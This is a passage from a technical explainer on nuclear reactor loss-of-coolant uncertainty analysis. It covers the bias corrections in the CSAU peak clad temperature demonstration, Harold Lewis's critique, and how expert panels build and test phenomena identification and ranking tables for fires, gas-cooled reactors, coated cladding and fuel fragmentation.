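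The first correction was for the hot channel, the part of the core where the fuel runs hottest. TRAC could have modelled it in detail, but the group left it out to save money. The correction was +63°F for the blowdown peak, +25°F for the first reflood peak and −14°F for the second.

The second was for dissolved nitrogen. Accumulators, the tanks that supply most of the emergency water, hold it under nitrogen at about 40 times atmospheric pressure, and some of the gas dissolves. When the water enters the depressurised cold legs, the nitrogen comes out of solution. It hinders steam from condensing, which keeps the pressure up and slows the flow from the accumulators, but it also pushes some water out of the cold legs towards the vessel. TRAC could model the nitrogen above the water but not the nitrogen dissolved in it. In a separate calculation, the dissolved nitrogen raised the reflood peaks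 by a net 18°F.

The third correction was for a programming error. TRAC's version of the Forslund-Rohsenow formula, which describes heat transfer to droplets in hot steam, overestimated the cooling and misrepresented the effect of scale. The group added 47°F to the blowdown peak, 84°F to the first reflood peak and 160°F to the second.

The group also corrected for steam binding, because TRAC did not adequately model how steam carries water out of the core. This correction lowered the first reflood peak by 9°F and raised the second by 106°F. The last correction, for emergency coolant bypass, best shows how the group calculated a correction from experimental results.

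### Why the bypass error changed sign with size

*Bias in Peak Clad Temperature Predictions Due to Uncertainties in Modeling*, a 1990 Brookhaven report by Rohatgi, Neymotin and colleagues, explains why they could not treat bypass like the seven sampled parameters. TRAC calculated bypass using seven sets of closure relations, including those for the contact area and drag between steam and water. Some of these had no basis in experiments relevant to a power plant. The relations also interact so strongly that a downcomer test cannot isolate the error in each one. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore measured the error in the combined result, the rate at which water fills the lower plenum.

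They compared TRAC with tests in four model downcomers and divided the predicted filling rate by the measured one:

| Size of downcomer relative to a plant | Predicted rate divided by measured rate |
|---|---|
| 1/15 | 1.19 |
| 2/15 | 1.13 |
| 1/5 | 0.70 |
| Full size (UPTF) | 0.50 |

For the two smallest rigs, TRAC predicted that too much water would reach the vessel, which is an error in the unsafe direction. At full size, it predicted half the measured amount. An analyst with data from only the smallest rigs would have concluded that the code underpredicted bypass and raised the predicted temperature, when the full-size tests showed that it should be lowered. The ratios between predicted and measured delivery in the small rigs scattered by nearly 0.4 around their averages, so the excess there could be chance. The shortfall at full size was well outside the scatter.

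The geometry helps explain the trend. The gap between the vessel wall and the core barrel is about 25 cm wide in UPTF but only 1.3 cm in one of the 1/15-scale rigs. In small rigs, water came down as a film on the wall or as globules that bridged the gap. UPTF was the only facility where experimenters saw it fall in columns beneath the cold legs farthest from the break. TRAC had no closure relations designed for these patterns, so Rohatgi and colleagues could not use the code to calculate the effect of scale and based the correction on the UPTF results alone.

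In UPTF the experimenters held the steam flow steady and measured how long the injected water took to start collecting in the lower plenum, and how fast it then collected:

| Steam flow (kg/s) | Measured delay (s) | TRAC delay (s) | Measured filling rate (kg/s) | TRAC filling rate (kg/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 7 | 644 | 512 |
| 200 | 7 | 16 | 699 | 360 |
| 300 | 9 | 20 | 840 | 199 |
| 400 | 6 or 11 | No delivery | 419 | 0 |
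| 440 | Not given | No delivery | Above zero | 0 |

Over the first three runs, TRAC's predicted delay averaged 2.67 times the measured delay, and its predicted filling rate averaged 0.52 of the measured rate. The two runs with the most steam were excluded from the average delay because TRAC predicted that the water would never arrive. Excluding them understated how pessimistic TRAC's predictions were, which kept the credit small.

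To apply these ratios to the plant, Rohatgi and colleagues split the refill phase of TRAC's accident calculation into four periods. The accumulators began to inject water 11.5 seconds after the break, and for the first six seconds the steam swept all of it away. From 17.5 to 22.9 seconds the steam was weak enough for water to fall, but none had yet reached the lower plenum. For the next half-second, water fell while steam still rose. From 23.4 seconds no steam rose, and the lower plenum was full at 33.5 seconds.

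Most of the correction came from the second period. TRAC calculated a delay of 5.4 seconds, but if its delays are too long by a factor of 2.67, the true delay is about 2.0 seconds and refill ends 3.4 seconds earlier. Correcting the error in the half-second of opposed flow moves the end of refill another 0.24 seconds earlier.

Rohatgi and colleagues claimed no reduction in refill time for the other two periods, although the evidence suggested that TRAC was pessimistic there too. Some water had reached the lower plenum even at the highest steam flow tested, so complete bypass in the plant should end earlier than they assumed. For the last period they had no data at low steam flows, but extrapolating from higher flows gave a ratio of 0.87, which would have cut more than another second from the refill time.

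During refill the hottest rod warmed at 5.2 K per second in TRAC's calculation. The correction to the peak temperature is therefore

−3.64 s × 5.2 K/s ≈ −19 K, or −34°F

The group applied it to both reflood peaks. The blowdown peak comes too early for bypass to affect it.

UPTF was the same size as the plant, but some of its conditions differed. Its emergency water was about 50 K below boiling, compared with 90 K in the plant calculation, and was injected at about 1,500 kg per second instead of 2,500. Both differences should make the plant condense more steam and let more water through than UPTF did. The larger weakness is that Rohatgi and colleagues had only five full-scale points, which they considered too few for any statistical analysis. The correction still enters the final sum as a fixed number with no uncertainty of its own.

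### The final sum

The complete calculation, in degrees Fahrenheit, is:

| | Blowdown peak | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean from sampling | 1162 | 978 | 758 |
| 95th percentile from sampling | 1447 | 1399 | 1336 |
| Hot channel | +63 | +25 | −14 |
| Dissolved nitrogen | – | +18 | +18 |
| Heat transfer formula | +47 | +84 | +160 |
| Steam binding | – | −9 | +106 |
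| Emergency coolant bypass | – | −34 | −34 |
| Sum of the biases | +110 | +84 | +236 |
| 95% value with biases | 1557 | 1483 | 1572 |

The governing result is the largest number in the last row:

1336 + 236 = 1572°F

This is 628°F below the limit of 2200°F, and Boyack and colleagues concluded that the plant had a significant margin. They calculated only the PCT, not the amounts of oxidation or hydrogen, reasoning that the cladding stayed too cool to react significantly with steam.

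Before the corrections, the blowdown peak was the highest at the 95% level, 48°F above the first reflood peak and 111°F above the second. The corrections added 126°F more to the second reflood peak than to the blowdown peak, making the second reflood peak 15°F higher. This difference is smaller than most of the individual corrections, and a modest change in any of several estimates would have reversed the order. With the biases included, the mean temperature was still highest during blowdown, at 1272°F, compared with 994°F for the second reflood peak.

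The second reflood peak overtakes the blowdown peak partly because its temperature is much less certain. The 95th percentile from sampling is 285°F above the mean for the blowdown peak and 578°F above it for the second reflood peak. Errors have had longer to accumulate by the second reflood peak, and its temperature depends on more processes. An analyst who considered only the most likely course of the accident would have focused on the blowdown peak, which is the wrong one for licensing.

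Corrections for two faults in TRAC, the heat transfer formula and the treatment of steam binding, account for 266°F of the second reflood peak. Boyack and colleagues pointed out that better models could eliminate both corrections. This would lower the total only to the extent that the bounding estimates had exaggerated the faults. If TRAC was calculating too much cooling, a repaired version would calculate a higher temperature before any corrections were added.

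### Harold Lewis's dissent

In January 1989 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards endorsed the method in *Code Scaling, Applicability, and Uncertainty (CSAU) Methodology for Determination of Uncertainty*. The committee thought NRC staff could use CSAU as a guide when reviewing applications, and companies could use it as a model for their own methods. It also agreed with a suggestion that the same general approach could help with research on severe accidents, in which the core melts. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, has since described CSAU in an appendix on scaling in its guidance for inspectors.

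One committee member, the physicist Harold Lewis, added comments applauding the effort and objecting only that the letter was too generous about uncertainty. The demonstration had involved a great deal of sensitivity analysis, but, he wrote, "sensitivity is not uncertainty". If a code shows that a 10% change in gap conductance moves the peak temperature by 40°F, the contribution to the uncertainty might be 10°F or 200°F, depending on how well anyone knows the gap conductance, which code runs cannot determine.

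CSAU, however, goes beyond sensitivity analysis. In steps 9 to 11, analysts use tests and plant data to determine how uncertain the inputs are, before calculating the effects in step 12. Lewis allowed for this by saying that sensitivity analysis is uninformative without prior knowledge of the input uncertainties. In the demonstration, that knowledge was incomplete. A 95th percentile depends on both the ranges of the inputs and the shapes of their distributions, but the group had evidence only for the ranges. It chose uniform distributions for lack of anything better.

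Lewis's other objection was harder to answer. Comparing a code with experiments should reveal its uncertainty, but developers use the same comparisons to improve the code (Lewis said that codes are "matured"). If they adjust a formula until it reproduces a test, later agreement with that test doesn't show how large the code's error would be in other circumstances, including a real accident. Freezing the code in step 4 prevents further adjustments during the assessment but doesn't undo earlier ones.

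The bypass analysis offers the best defence. Nobody had tuned Version 14.3 of TRAC to fit the full-scale downcomer tests, since it predicted no coolant delivery in two of the five runs and far too little in the others. Those comparisons measured a real prediction error, and the group included the result in the sum. But Rohatgi and colleagues called their report a major exception among the assessments for the demonstration because it could use full-scale data. The much larger corrections for the heat transfer formula and steam binding lacked such data.

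Framatome's later method adds a second check. According to Carlson, its developers estimated the biases in their code from 130 separate-effect tests at 15 facilities. They then applied those biases to calculations of integral tests in LOFT, Semiscale and one of the Japanese facilities with heated cores, and the predicted peak temperatures generally moved closer to the measurements. Applying the biases could easily have made the agreement worse, so the improvement supports the approach. It is still weaker evidence than a new experiment would provide, because the integral test results were public long before anyone chose the code's models.

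Lewis wanted to know how likely it is that a real accident would be 100°F hotter than the code predicts. The demonstration yields a probability of that kind, but it holds only if the ranges are right, the uniform distributions are close enough, and the experts left out nothing important. The demonstration does not estimate the probability that any of these conditions is met.

This plant had enough margin to tolerate a large error in the estimated uncertainty. If the difference between the mean and the 95% value for the second reflood peak were twice the group's estimate, the total would be about 2150°F, still just under the limit, though that figure leaves out the extra heat from zirconium burning in steam at such temperatures. A plant that had used the new rule to raise its power until the calculated total reached 2150°F would not have this margin, and underestimating the uncertainty by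 100°F would put it over the limit.

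## How experts build a phenomena ranking table

Experts rank the phenomena in an accident because quantifying all of them would be impractical. *Modified Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) for Uncertainty Analysis* (Gol-Mohamad, Modarres and Mosleh) cites an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency list of 67 physical phenomena in loss-of-coolant accidents. Each phenomenon kept in an uncertainty calculation needs its own tests, range and code runs. Analysts must also consider how the phenomena interact, and cutting the list from 67 to seven would reduce the number of pairs from 2,211 to 21.

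Leaving most processes out does little harm if a few dominate. Suppose one process contributes an uncertainty of 200°F to the PCT and ten others contribute 20°F each. If the errors are independent, the total is:

√(200² + 10 × 20²) ≈ 210°F

Ignoring the ten minor processes therefore understates the uncertainty by only 10°F. But if their errors all push the temperature in the same direction, together they add another 200°F. The case for ranking depends on the minor errors being independent as well as small.

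### From an objective to a screening rule

Gol-Mohamad and colleagues divide the procedure into eight steps. An early table for L-Reactor at the Savannah River Site illustrates them. L-Reactor made material for US nuclear weapons and was very different from a power plant. To prepare an uncertainty calculation, Hanson, Wilson and colleagues ranked the processes that would follow a complete break in one of its six cooling loops, in *Development of a PIRT (Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table)*.

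After specifying the objective, the plant and the accident, the panel chooses a figure of merit, the result by which it judges each phenomenon's importance. In licensing, this is often the PCT. Hanson and colleagues considered four candidates for the first seconds of the accident. Requiring only that the core keep a coolable shape would have restricted the reactor's power least, but they doubted that there were enough data to evaluate the uncertainty. There were enough data for a ban on any boiling on the fuel surface, but it was too restrictive. They chose the point at which significant amounts of steam form in the coolant. This might prove stricter than necessary, but experiments could support it.

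The panel then divides the accident into phases and the plant into components, because the same process can matter in one phase and not in another. In the L-Reactor table, the flow out of the break scored 7 out of 9 for about the first two seconds of the accident, when falling coolant flow could overheat the fuel before the reactor shut down. It scored only 3 once emergency cooling took over.

For each phase and component, the experts list every plausible phenomenon. They use the word loosely, so a list may include the temperature of an accumulator as well as a physical process such as water flashing to steam. For NRC's *A Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) Exercise for Nuclear Power Plant*, seven fire specialists debated at length how a phenomenon differs from a parameter and ended up listing both. For example, they listed heat transfer to a wall as a phenomenon and the wall's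 density and thermal conductivity as key parameters.

Once the panel has ranked the list, analysts can check the result with sensitivity calculations, varying one process at a time to see how much the figure of merit changes. These calculations cannot reveal the importance of a process that the code does not model, such as the dissolved nitrogen missing from TRAC. Experts are supposed to rank processes by their importance in the plant, regardless of the code they use. One group working on L-Reactor lowered a score after realising that problems with a code had influenced it.

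Finally, the panel applies a screening rule to decide which processes go forward. Some panels keep only those ranked high, while others also keep the medium ones. Hanson and colleagues defined scores of 4 to 6 as medium but treated everything from 5 upwards as dominant, retaining about 27% of the plausible items. The cut-off depends partly on budget, since a lower one requires more tests and code runs.

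### Ranking by vote

In the simplest ranking method, each expert votes high, medium or low. On the fire panel, "high" meant a first-order effect on the figure of merit, "medium" a secondary effect, and "low" an effect so small that the model could leave the process out. Members could also vote "uncertain" for a process that might be important but needed a sensitivity study or an exploratory experiment first.

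Each member gave an individual opinion, and a moderator then drew out the reasons and looked for agreement without forcing a consensus. Where members still disagreed, the report recorded their reasons and used the majority vote to set priorities. It identified members only by code letters, so readers could see how the votes split but not who cast them.

The votes depended heavily on the scenario. The panel ranked sprinkler performance as highly important where sprinklers might control the fire. For a high-pressure spray of burning oil, it ranked sprinkler activation low because it expected the sprinklers to fail anyway. A low score can therefore mean that a safety system would be useless in that accident, though it may be useful in others.

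### Ranking by pairwise comparison

According to Gol-Mohamad and colleagues, people judge the relative importance of four or five items well but get worse as the list grows. The Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty developed as a general decision-making method, reduces a long list to comparisons between two items at a time. *Ranking Significant Phenomena in Physical Systems* (Dimenna and Larson, 1990) explains how to use it for reactor accidents.

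For each pair, the expert says how much more important one item is than the other. On Saaty's scale, 1 means equal importance, 3 weakly greater, 5 strongly greater, 7 demonstrably greater and 9 absolutely greater, with even numbers for judgements in between. Suppose an expert is comparing three influences on the blowdown peak. The expert judges stored heat slightly more important than break flow (2) and strongly more important than pump behaviour (5), and break flow weakly more important than pump behaviour (3). Each number in the table compares the item on the left with the item at the top, and the reverse comparison is its reciprocal:

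| | Stored heat | Break flow | Pump behaviour | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored heat | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Break flow | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 0.31 |
| Pump behaviour | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.11 |

To find the weights, multiply the numbers in each row and take the cube root. This gives 2.15 for stored heat, 1.14 for break flow and 0.41 for pump behaviour. Dividing each by their sum, 3.70, gives weights that add up to 1. In general, the weights come from the table's principal eigenvector, the set of weights w that satisfies

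A w = λ w

where A is the table of comparisons and λ is the largest number for which a solution exists. For three items, the cube-root method gives exactly the same answer.

The value of λ also measures how consistent the judgements are. The expert judged stored heat to be twice as important as break flow, and break flow three times as important as pump behaviour. Stored heat should then be six times as important as pump behaviour, but the expert said five. Perfectly consistent judgements about n items give λ = n, and here λ is 3.004 for three items. The usual measure of inconsistency is (λ − n)/(n − 1), divided by its average for tables filled in at random. That average is about 0.58 for three items, so the inconsistency here is 0.003, far below the customary limit of 0.1.

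An expert who ranked A over B, B over C and C over A, each by a factor of three, would get a consistency ratio of 1.15, worse than the average random table. The three weights would be equal, so someone who saw only the weights would think the expert considered the items equally important. The ratio detects such contradictions, but a perfectly consistent expert can still be wrong about the physics.

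In a full reactor analysis, experts compare the components with one another and then compare the processes within each component. A process's overall score combines its own weight with its component's. The weights within a group add up to 1, so the more processes a component has, the lower each one tends to score. Dimenna and Larson therefore rescale each group so that its top process gets the component's full weight. This overstates the importance of minor processes, but they accept that because analysts usually discard those processes anyway.

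The numerical scale also affects the result. Dimenna and Larson found that the 1–9 scale tended to give too little weight to items of medium or low importance, and they tried a 1–5 scale with the same verbal definitions. Converting the expert's judgements above to that scale changes the weights from 58%, 31% and 11% to 50%, 33% and 17%. In their own example of choosing between three cars, switching scales reversed the order of the bottom two. Small differences between weights therefore mean little.

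In Hanson and colleagues' work on the L-Reactor, three separate groups first ranked the processes, then used pairwise comparison to look for inconsistencies and to combine the scores for processes and components. The method requires a separate judgement for each pair, and analysts can record the reason for each one, which makes the ranking easier for an outsider to audit.

### Why panels added a score for knowledge

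The L-Reactor table scored only importance, so it was open to Harold Lewis's objection that sensitivity is not uncertainty. Decay heat, for example, strongly affects the PCT, but it is well understood and codes have well-developed formulas for it. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues therefore gave it high importance and low uncertainty. If a 1% error in decay heat changed the PCT by 10°F, and engineers knew decay heat to within 2%, it would contribute 20°F of uncertainty. A process with a third of that effect per 1% error would contribute 100°F if engineers knew it only to within 30%.

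Later panels scored knowledge separately. The report on the fire panel combined the two scores into priority levels:

| | Low knowledge | Medium knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| High importance | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| Medium importance | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 4 |
| Low importance | Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 4 |

Level 3 was for phenomena that the panel marked "uncertain" on either scale. Level 1 phenomena became the first candidates for research, because better knowledge of them could improve the prediction most. More research on decay heat, or on a poorly understood process that hardly affects the result, would change the prediction little.

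A code may need to model a process even if that process is a low research priority. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues kept a process in their uncertainty analysis only if it scored at least medium on both importance and uncertainty. That rule excludes decay heat from the uncertainty analysis, but the code must still calculate it.

Panels have defined levels of knowledge in different ways. In two of the NRC's exercises, "low" meant 0–30% of complete knowledge, "medium" 30–70% and "high" 70–100%. These percentages are hard to interpret because nobody knows what complete knowledge of a partly understood process would include. The fire panel's definitions are easier to check. It gave models a high score only if there was at least one mature model that the panel believed would work over the full range of conditions. It gave separate scores for the existing data and for how easily researchers could get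 more.

The two scores are also not fully independent. Experts need some understanding of a process to judge its importance, so their importance scores are least reliable where knowledge is poorest. A process could rank low because nobody has seen its full effect. The "uncertain" vote helps only if the experts recognise that they don't know how important the process is.

### Fires, gas-cooled reactors and coated cladding

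The method spread well beyond the calculation it was made for. Wilson and Boyack (1998), in *The role of the PIRT process*, discussed its role in experiments, code development and code use. Coles, Short and colleagues (2020), in *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Technique (PIRT) Exercise*, used it to decide which types of reactor shutdown a risk assessment should cover, so their panel ranked operating states and outages instead of physical processes.

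The fire exercise was NRC's first use of the method for fire modelling. The seven experts, four of whom had modelled fires in nuclear plants before, met three times for three days each. They considered four main fires, two of them in three versions, each with its own figure of merit. For a fire in the main control room, the figure of merit was the time at which the operators would have to leave. For other fires, it was the failure of cables needed to shut the reactor down safely, or the collapse of a building's steel frame.

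The Level 1 list included the spread of fire along cables, fires in electrical cabinets, and smoke detection in congested spaces. Nowlen, Olivier and colleagues (2008), in a shorter paper with the same title, report that the panel split sharply over smoke detectors. Everyone accepted the existing formulas for a substantial fire under a flat, open ceiling, but some members did not trust them around obstructions, which are common in nuclear plants. Manual firefighting was also important and poorly understood, but the panel saw little prospect of getting the data a fire model would need to predict it. A Level 1 ranking therefore does not show that research can fill the gap in knowledge.

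In 2007 NRC used five panels to rank phenomena for a planned gas-cooled reactor that would make both electricity and hydrogen. The panels covered accidents, the release of radioactive material, high-temperature metals, graphite, and the hydrogen plant. NRC's *Next Generation Nuclear Plant Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs)* gives the results of the accident panel, which had a chair and ten members. That panel's main figure of merit was the radiation dose to people, and its secondary ones included fuel failure and component temperatures.

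The designers had not yet chosen between two types of core, so the panel had to consider both. It identified eight major concerns that combined high importance with medium or low knowledge. Five of them arise in normal operation, including helium that bypasses the coolant channels and the release of radioactive silver from the fuel. Normal operation matters because it determines how hot the fuel is, and how much radioactive material has already escaped from it, when an accident begins. The NRC planned to use the rankings to choose research, develop its own analysis tools, specify tests and review applicants' safety cases. Two members, however, submitted scores only for normal operation and for accidents that change the rate of the chain reaction.

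The coated-cladding exercise of April 2019 had a more direct regulatory use. Manufacturers were developing cladding with a thin layer of chromium or a chromium compound to help fuel better withstand accidents. Geelhood and Luscher (2019), in *Degradation and Failure Phenomena of Accident Tolerant Fuel Concepts*, describe a panel of eight experts on coatings, radiation damage and reactor accidents. Two could not attend, so six did the ranking. They scored 23 known ways fuel can be damaged by how much a coating might affect each, then considered new ones that the coating might introduce.

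For accidents, the experts gave high rankings to brittle cladding and to cracks, peeling and manufacturing defects in the coating. They thought the coating would probably reduce embrittlement but wanted new criteria for it. Geelhood and Luscher note that some coated samples became brittle after only 2–4% oxidation, far below the legal limit of 17%. They also report coatings that cracked once the metal stretched by more than 4%, whereas cladding that balloons in a loss-of-coolant accident can stretch by 10–50%.

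The panel defined importance as influence on the design criteria for known types of damage, but as how likely the damage was to occur for new types. Under the second definition, a common but harmless crack could outrank a rare and dangerous one, so readers cannot compare the two sets of scores directly.

NRC nevertheless used the results quickly. Its draft guidance for staff reviewing coated cladding referred extensively to the panel's table, according to the agency's notice on the draft. The agency issued the final version, *Supplemental Guidance Regarding the Chromium-Coated Zirconium Alloy Fuel Cladding* (2020), less than nine months after the panel met. NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process* calls the exercise "instrumental" in developing that guidance.

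## Evidence on the reliability of expert rankings

The NRC relied on six experts' rankings when it wrote its guidance on coated cladding, and another six might have ranked the same kinds of damage differently. The evidence on how much panels differ comes mainly from large-break loss-of-coolant accidents, for which several teams have produced rankings. Gol-Mohamad and colleagues compared three lists for similar four-loop plants: one from the CSAU demonstration, one from Westinghouse and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), and one from AREVA (now Framatome). The lists differed so much that Gol-Mohamad's team called the disagreement a serious issue for the method.

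### Three lists for the same accident

In *Integrated Methodology for Thermal-Hydraulics Uncertainty Analysis (IMTHUA)*, Pourgol-Mohammad (2007), who also led that comparison, counts 30 phenomena in the Westinghouse list and 17 in the CSAU list. Most of the gap comes from what each list counts as a phenomenon. Twelve of the Westinghouse entries describe the plant before the break, such as the accumulator water temperature and the power distribution across the core. CSAU handles the reactor's initial state in a separate step, so its list contains few such entries. Without those twelve, the Westinghouse list has 18 entries, close to CSAU's 17.

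The lists also agree on much of the physics. All three include the flow out of the break, emergency coolant bypass, steam binding, nitrogen from the accumulators, and heat transfer from the rods to the coolant. However, CSAU's list was already public when the other two teams did their work, so the overlap is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent panels would be.

Other differences do concern physics. Only the CSAU list includes pump behaviour, and only the Westinghouse list covers rods that swell and burst, with entries for the burst temperature and the density of the fuel afterwards. AREVA's list omits the conductivity of the fuel and of the gap between pellet and cladding, although the CSAU group treated both as important enough to sample.

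The experts may disagree about whether to include bursting because some picture an average accident and others an unusually hot one. Cladding balloons at about 800°C, according to NRC's *Implications From the Phenomenon Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs)*, a 2001 staff report. In the CSAU demonstration, the average blowdown peak was 628°C, but the final 95% value was 856°C.

*Phenomena identification and ranking tables (PIRT) for LBLOCA* describes a cleaner test, which the NRC sponsored in the 1980s. Two teams ranked the processes in the same accident at the same time. A panel of experts picked the processes they considered most important, while a team of analysts listed every plausible process and ranked them by pairwise comparison. Because the teams used different methods, any difference between their rankings could come from the methods as well as the people.

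Gol-Mohamad and colleagues propose a handbook of all the phenomena, conditions and component functions that could matter in a given accident, so that panels would start from the same list. The handbook would reduce disagreements over definitions, but experts could still disagree about how much each item matters.

### Disagreement within one panel

In 1999 and 2000 the NRC held a ranking exercise on high-burnup fuel. Burnup is the energy produced per tonne of fuel, and at high values the structure of the pellets changes and the cladding corrodes faster. NRC's *Phenomenon Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs) for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2001) describes a panel of 22 members. Earlier panels of six to eight had usually agreed on one score for each item. The new panel was too large to do this, so members voted, and only on items about which they had a firm opinion. They worked in two groups,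 one ranking items for computer calculations and the other for experiments.

The groups disagreed about fuel relocation, in which broken pieces of pellet move down inside a rod and collect where the cladding has ballooned, producing extra heat there. For tests on complete fuel rods, the experimental group gave relocation one of the highest importance scores and the lowest knowledge score of any important item. The analytical group gave it rather low importance, so research planners using the two groups' tables would have reached opposite conclusions.

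Some results also depended on very few votes. The panel converted votes into scores and flagged an item only if its importance score was above 75 and its knowledge score was below 75. More than ten items in one set of tests were not flagged because one of their scores was exactly 75. A single vote for low importance lowered the score for the choice of cladding alloy in quench tests to 60. The NRC's staff thought this was probably too low, since very few quench tests had used high-burnup fuel.

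The order of the discussion also affected the rankings. The experimental group ranked six kinds of test, placing quench tests second and mechanical tests fourth. One expert then reminded the others that the 17% oxidation limit is based on Hobson's ring tests, not on quench tests. The group added ring tests to the fourth category but never ranked the whole list again, so ring tests stayed below quench tests. The NRC's staff judged that order wrong and added ring tests to the agency's own programme.

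### Checking rankings against calculations

Dimenna and Larson checked their ranking by asking whether it made sense to experienced engineers. But the same engineering experience had produced the ranking, so this check could not reveal a mistake the engineers shared.

Scaling analysis offers a more independent check, which Pourgol-Mohammad recommends. The analyst writes equations for the system and divides every term by the one that drives the change. The results show how large each process is relative to the driver. For a fuel rod during refill, a simplified equation for the temperature T is

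dT/dt = H + Z − S

where H is heating by radioactive decay, Z is heating by the reaction of zirconium with steam, and S is cooling by steam. Suppose these are worth 5, 0.1 and 2 K per second. Dividing by H gives 1, 0.02 and 0.4, so decay heat ranks first, steam cooling second and the zirconium reaction a distant third.

Characteristic times give the same order. Acting alone, decay heat would change the temperature by 100 K in 20 seconds, steam cooling in 50 seconds and the zirconium reaction in 1,000 seconds. If refill lasts about 20 seconds, the reaction would change the temperature very little. At around 1500°C, however, it could produce as much heat as radioactive decay and would rank equal first. A ranking by this method is therefore valid only for the conditions the analyst assumed. The analyst must also decide which terms to include, and their sizes often come from closure relations.

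Yurko and Buongiorno (2011), in *Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Reactor Safety Analysis*, propose ranking processes by their influence in the safety code. They reason that analysts carry uncertainties through the code, so they should concentrate on the processes that dominate its result. This makes sense for planning code runs, but it cannot establish whether an expert panel ranked the processes correctly for the actual reactor.

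Some licensing codes long omitted the decline in fuel's thermal conductivity as it ages, so their sensitivity results would have missed its effect, just as TRAC could not have ranked dissolved nitrogen. Experts also learn partly from code runs, so they may agree with a code because they have learned its errors. Neither the experts nor the codes predicted the early quench in LOFT's first nuclear test.

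Martin (2011), in *Quantifying Phenomenological Importance in Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainty Analyses*, compared calculated rankings from a sample problem for AREVA's method with the original CSAU table. He presents this kind of analysis as a way to validate the engineering judgements behind a method. A close match would be reassuring, but it would show only that the CSAU experts' rankings agreed with those calculated by AREVA's code.

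Prošek (2025), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis for Hot-Leg LOCA in Two-Loop PWR*, studied a 3-inch break in a hot leg, where cold emergency water could damage the reactor vessel while it was still hot or under pressure. Prošek changed 15 inputs one at a time in 30 code runs, then varied all 15 together at random in 208 runs. Both methods identified the same four inputs as most influential, with slight differences in their order. Changing one input at a time therefore worked well as a first screen in this case, with fewer runs, though it can miss interactions between inputs.

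The agreement is between two ways of using the same code, with inputs that experts had chosen beforehand. An earlier conference paper, Prošek's *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis of Hot Leg Loss of Coolant Accident* (2023), explains that the inputs came from a European project on a four-loop plant. The project's partners had ranked the phenomena by judgement after considering tables for other accidents. Prošek then left out four inputs, including the initial nitrogen volume in the accumulators, as not very significant for this break.

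The code version in the 2023 paper had 50 new adjustable parameters for studying uncertainty, 27 of them for heat transfer between steam and water. None of the 15 inputs the experts chose was a coefficient for that heat transfer. The calculations could show that some of the chosen inputs had little effect, but not whether the experts had omitted an important one.

The ranking also changed during the accident, which supports the practice of scoring each phase separately. The vessel wall temperature depended most on the starting pressure at about 1,000 seconds, on a coefficient in the break-flow model at about 3,000 seconds, and on the temperature of the injected water after 4,000 seconds.

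### How panels treated fuel relocation and dispersal

When a rod bursts, fuel fragments can move around inside it (relocation) and also escape into the cooling system (dispersal). EPRI describes relocation as a previously addressed problem and dispersal as a more recent concern. By 2021 the NRC had concluded from extensive research that fragmentation, relocation and dispersal all correlate with burnup. The US burnup limit is 62 gigawatt-days per tonne, averaged over the most heavily used rod, and the industry wants to raise it to about 75.

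Rankings of the large-break accident have treated relocation very differently:

| Ranking | Treatment of fuel relocation |
|---|---|
| CSAU demonstration, 1988 | Not listed |
| Westinghouse and EPRI, 1998 | Listed among the fuel-rod models |
| NRC's high-burnup panel, 2001 | High for tests on complete rods, rather low for calculations, last among six kinds of separate-effect test |
| AREVA, 2005 | Not listed |
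| Gol-Mohamad and colleagues, 2006 | Low importance in an illustrative table |
| NRC's fragmentation panel, 2024 | A main subject of the exercise |

The problem was already known at the time of the early omissions. The NRC had assessed it in 1984 under the title "Fuel Crumbling During LOCA" and given it low priority. The NRC based that rating on the assumption that water could still cool the core after the cladding passed 2200°F, which most safety analyses do not assume. In 2001 NRC staff acknowledged that the rating might be wrong.

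The staff had taken no active part in planning a loss-of-coolant test at Halden, a research reactor in Norway, partly because they saw relocation as a low priority. The high-burnup panel helped change their minds, and they joined the planning after its experimental group ranked relocation highly. If the two groups had averaged their scores into a single table, that high ranking would have been easier to miss.

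The panel was less well prepared for fuel dispersal because of its figure of merit. For loss-of-coolant accidents, it ranked items by their effect on whether the cladding would break into pieces. Fine fuel can escape through a hole in otherwise intact cladding, but this criterion does not count that as a failure. The panel recommended measuring how much fuel left the rods in tests, but its tables for plant calculations had no category for what happened to the fuel afterward.

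*Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables on High Burnup Fuel Fragmentation, Relocation, Dispersal* (Palazov, Bolger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a new exercise that the NRC held from October 2023 to March 2024. The tables for loss-of-coolant accidents keep the seven categories that the 2001 panel used for plant calculations and add two, one for dispersal and one for where the fuel goes and what it does there. At least one expert, Wolfgang Wiesenack, contributed to both exercises, so the new categories did not come from an entirely new group.

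King (2024) reports in *Summary of the December 4 to 7, 2023, Phenomenon Identification and Ranking* that the panel's main concern was whether water could still cool the core. Members thought that escaped fuel was unlikely to restart the chain reaction, and that existing methods could confirm this. The effect on cooling would depend heavily on how much fuel was released and the size of the particles. The spacer grids that hold the rods apart might reduce the release by restraining the cladding, but they could also affect how particles travel through the core.

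Members thought little was known about how fuel moves through the cooling system. They suggested that pessimistic bounding calculations might be useful while researchers developed and tested realistic models. They also planned to rank the remaining items individually before meeting to combine their scores, which makes it harder for one persuasive speaker to influence every score.

A panel can also overlook published data. After the 2001 exercise, older reports came to light showing that E110, a Russian cladding alloy containing 1% niobium, lost its ductility after about 6% oxidation, well within the legal limit. M5, a cladding recently introduced in the United States, had the same nominal composition, although early tests suggested that it behaved more like the standard alloy. The panel had rated the choice of alloy as very important in four of its six kinds of test, which was consistent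 with the E110 data, but its discussions ended before anyone recognised the significance of those data. The NRC's exercises now begin with a literature review, which should make such oversights less likely.

### Scoring experts on known answers

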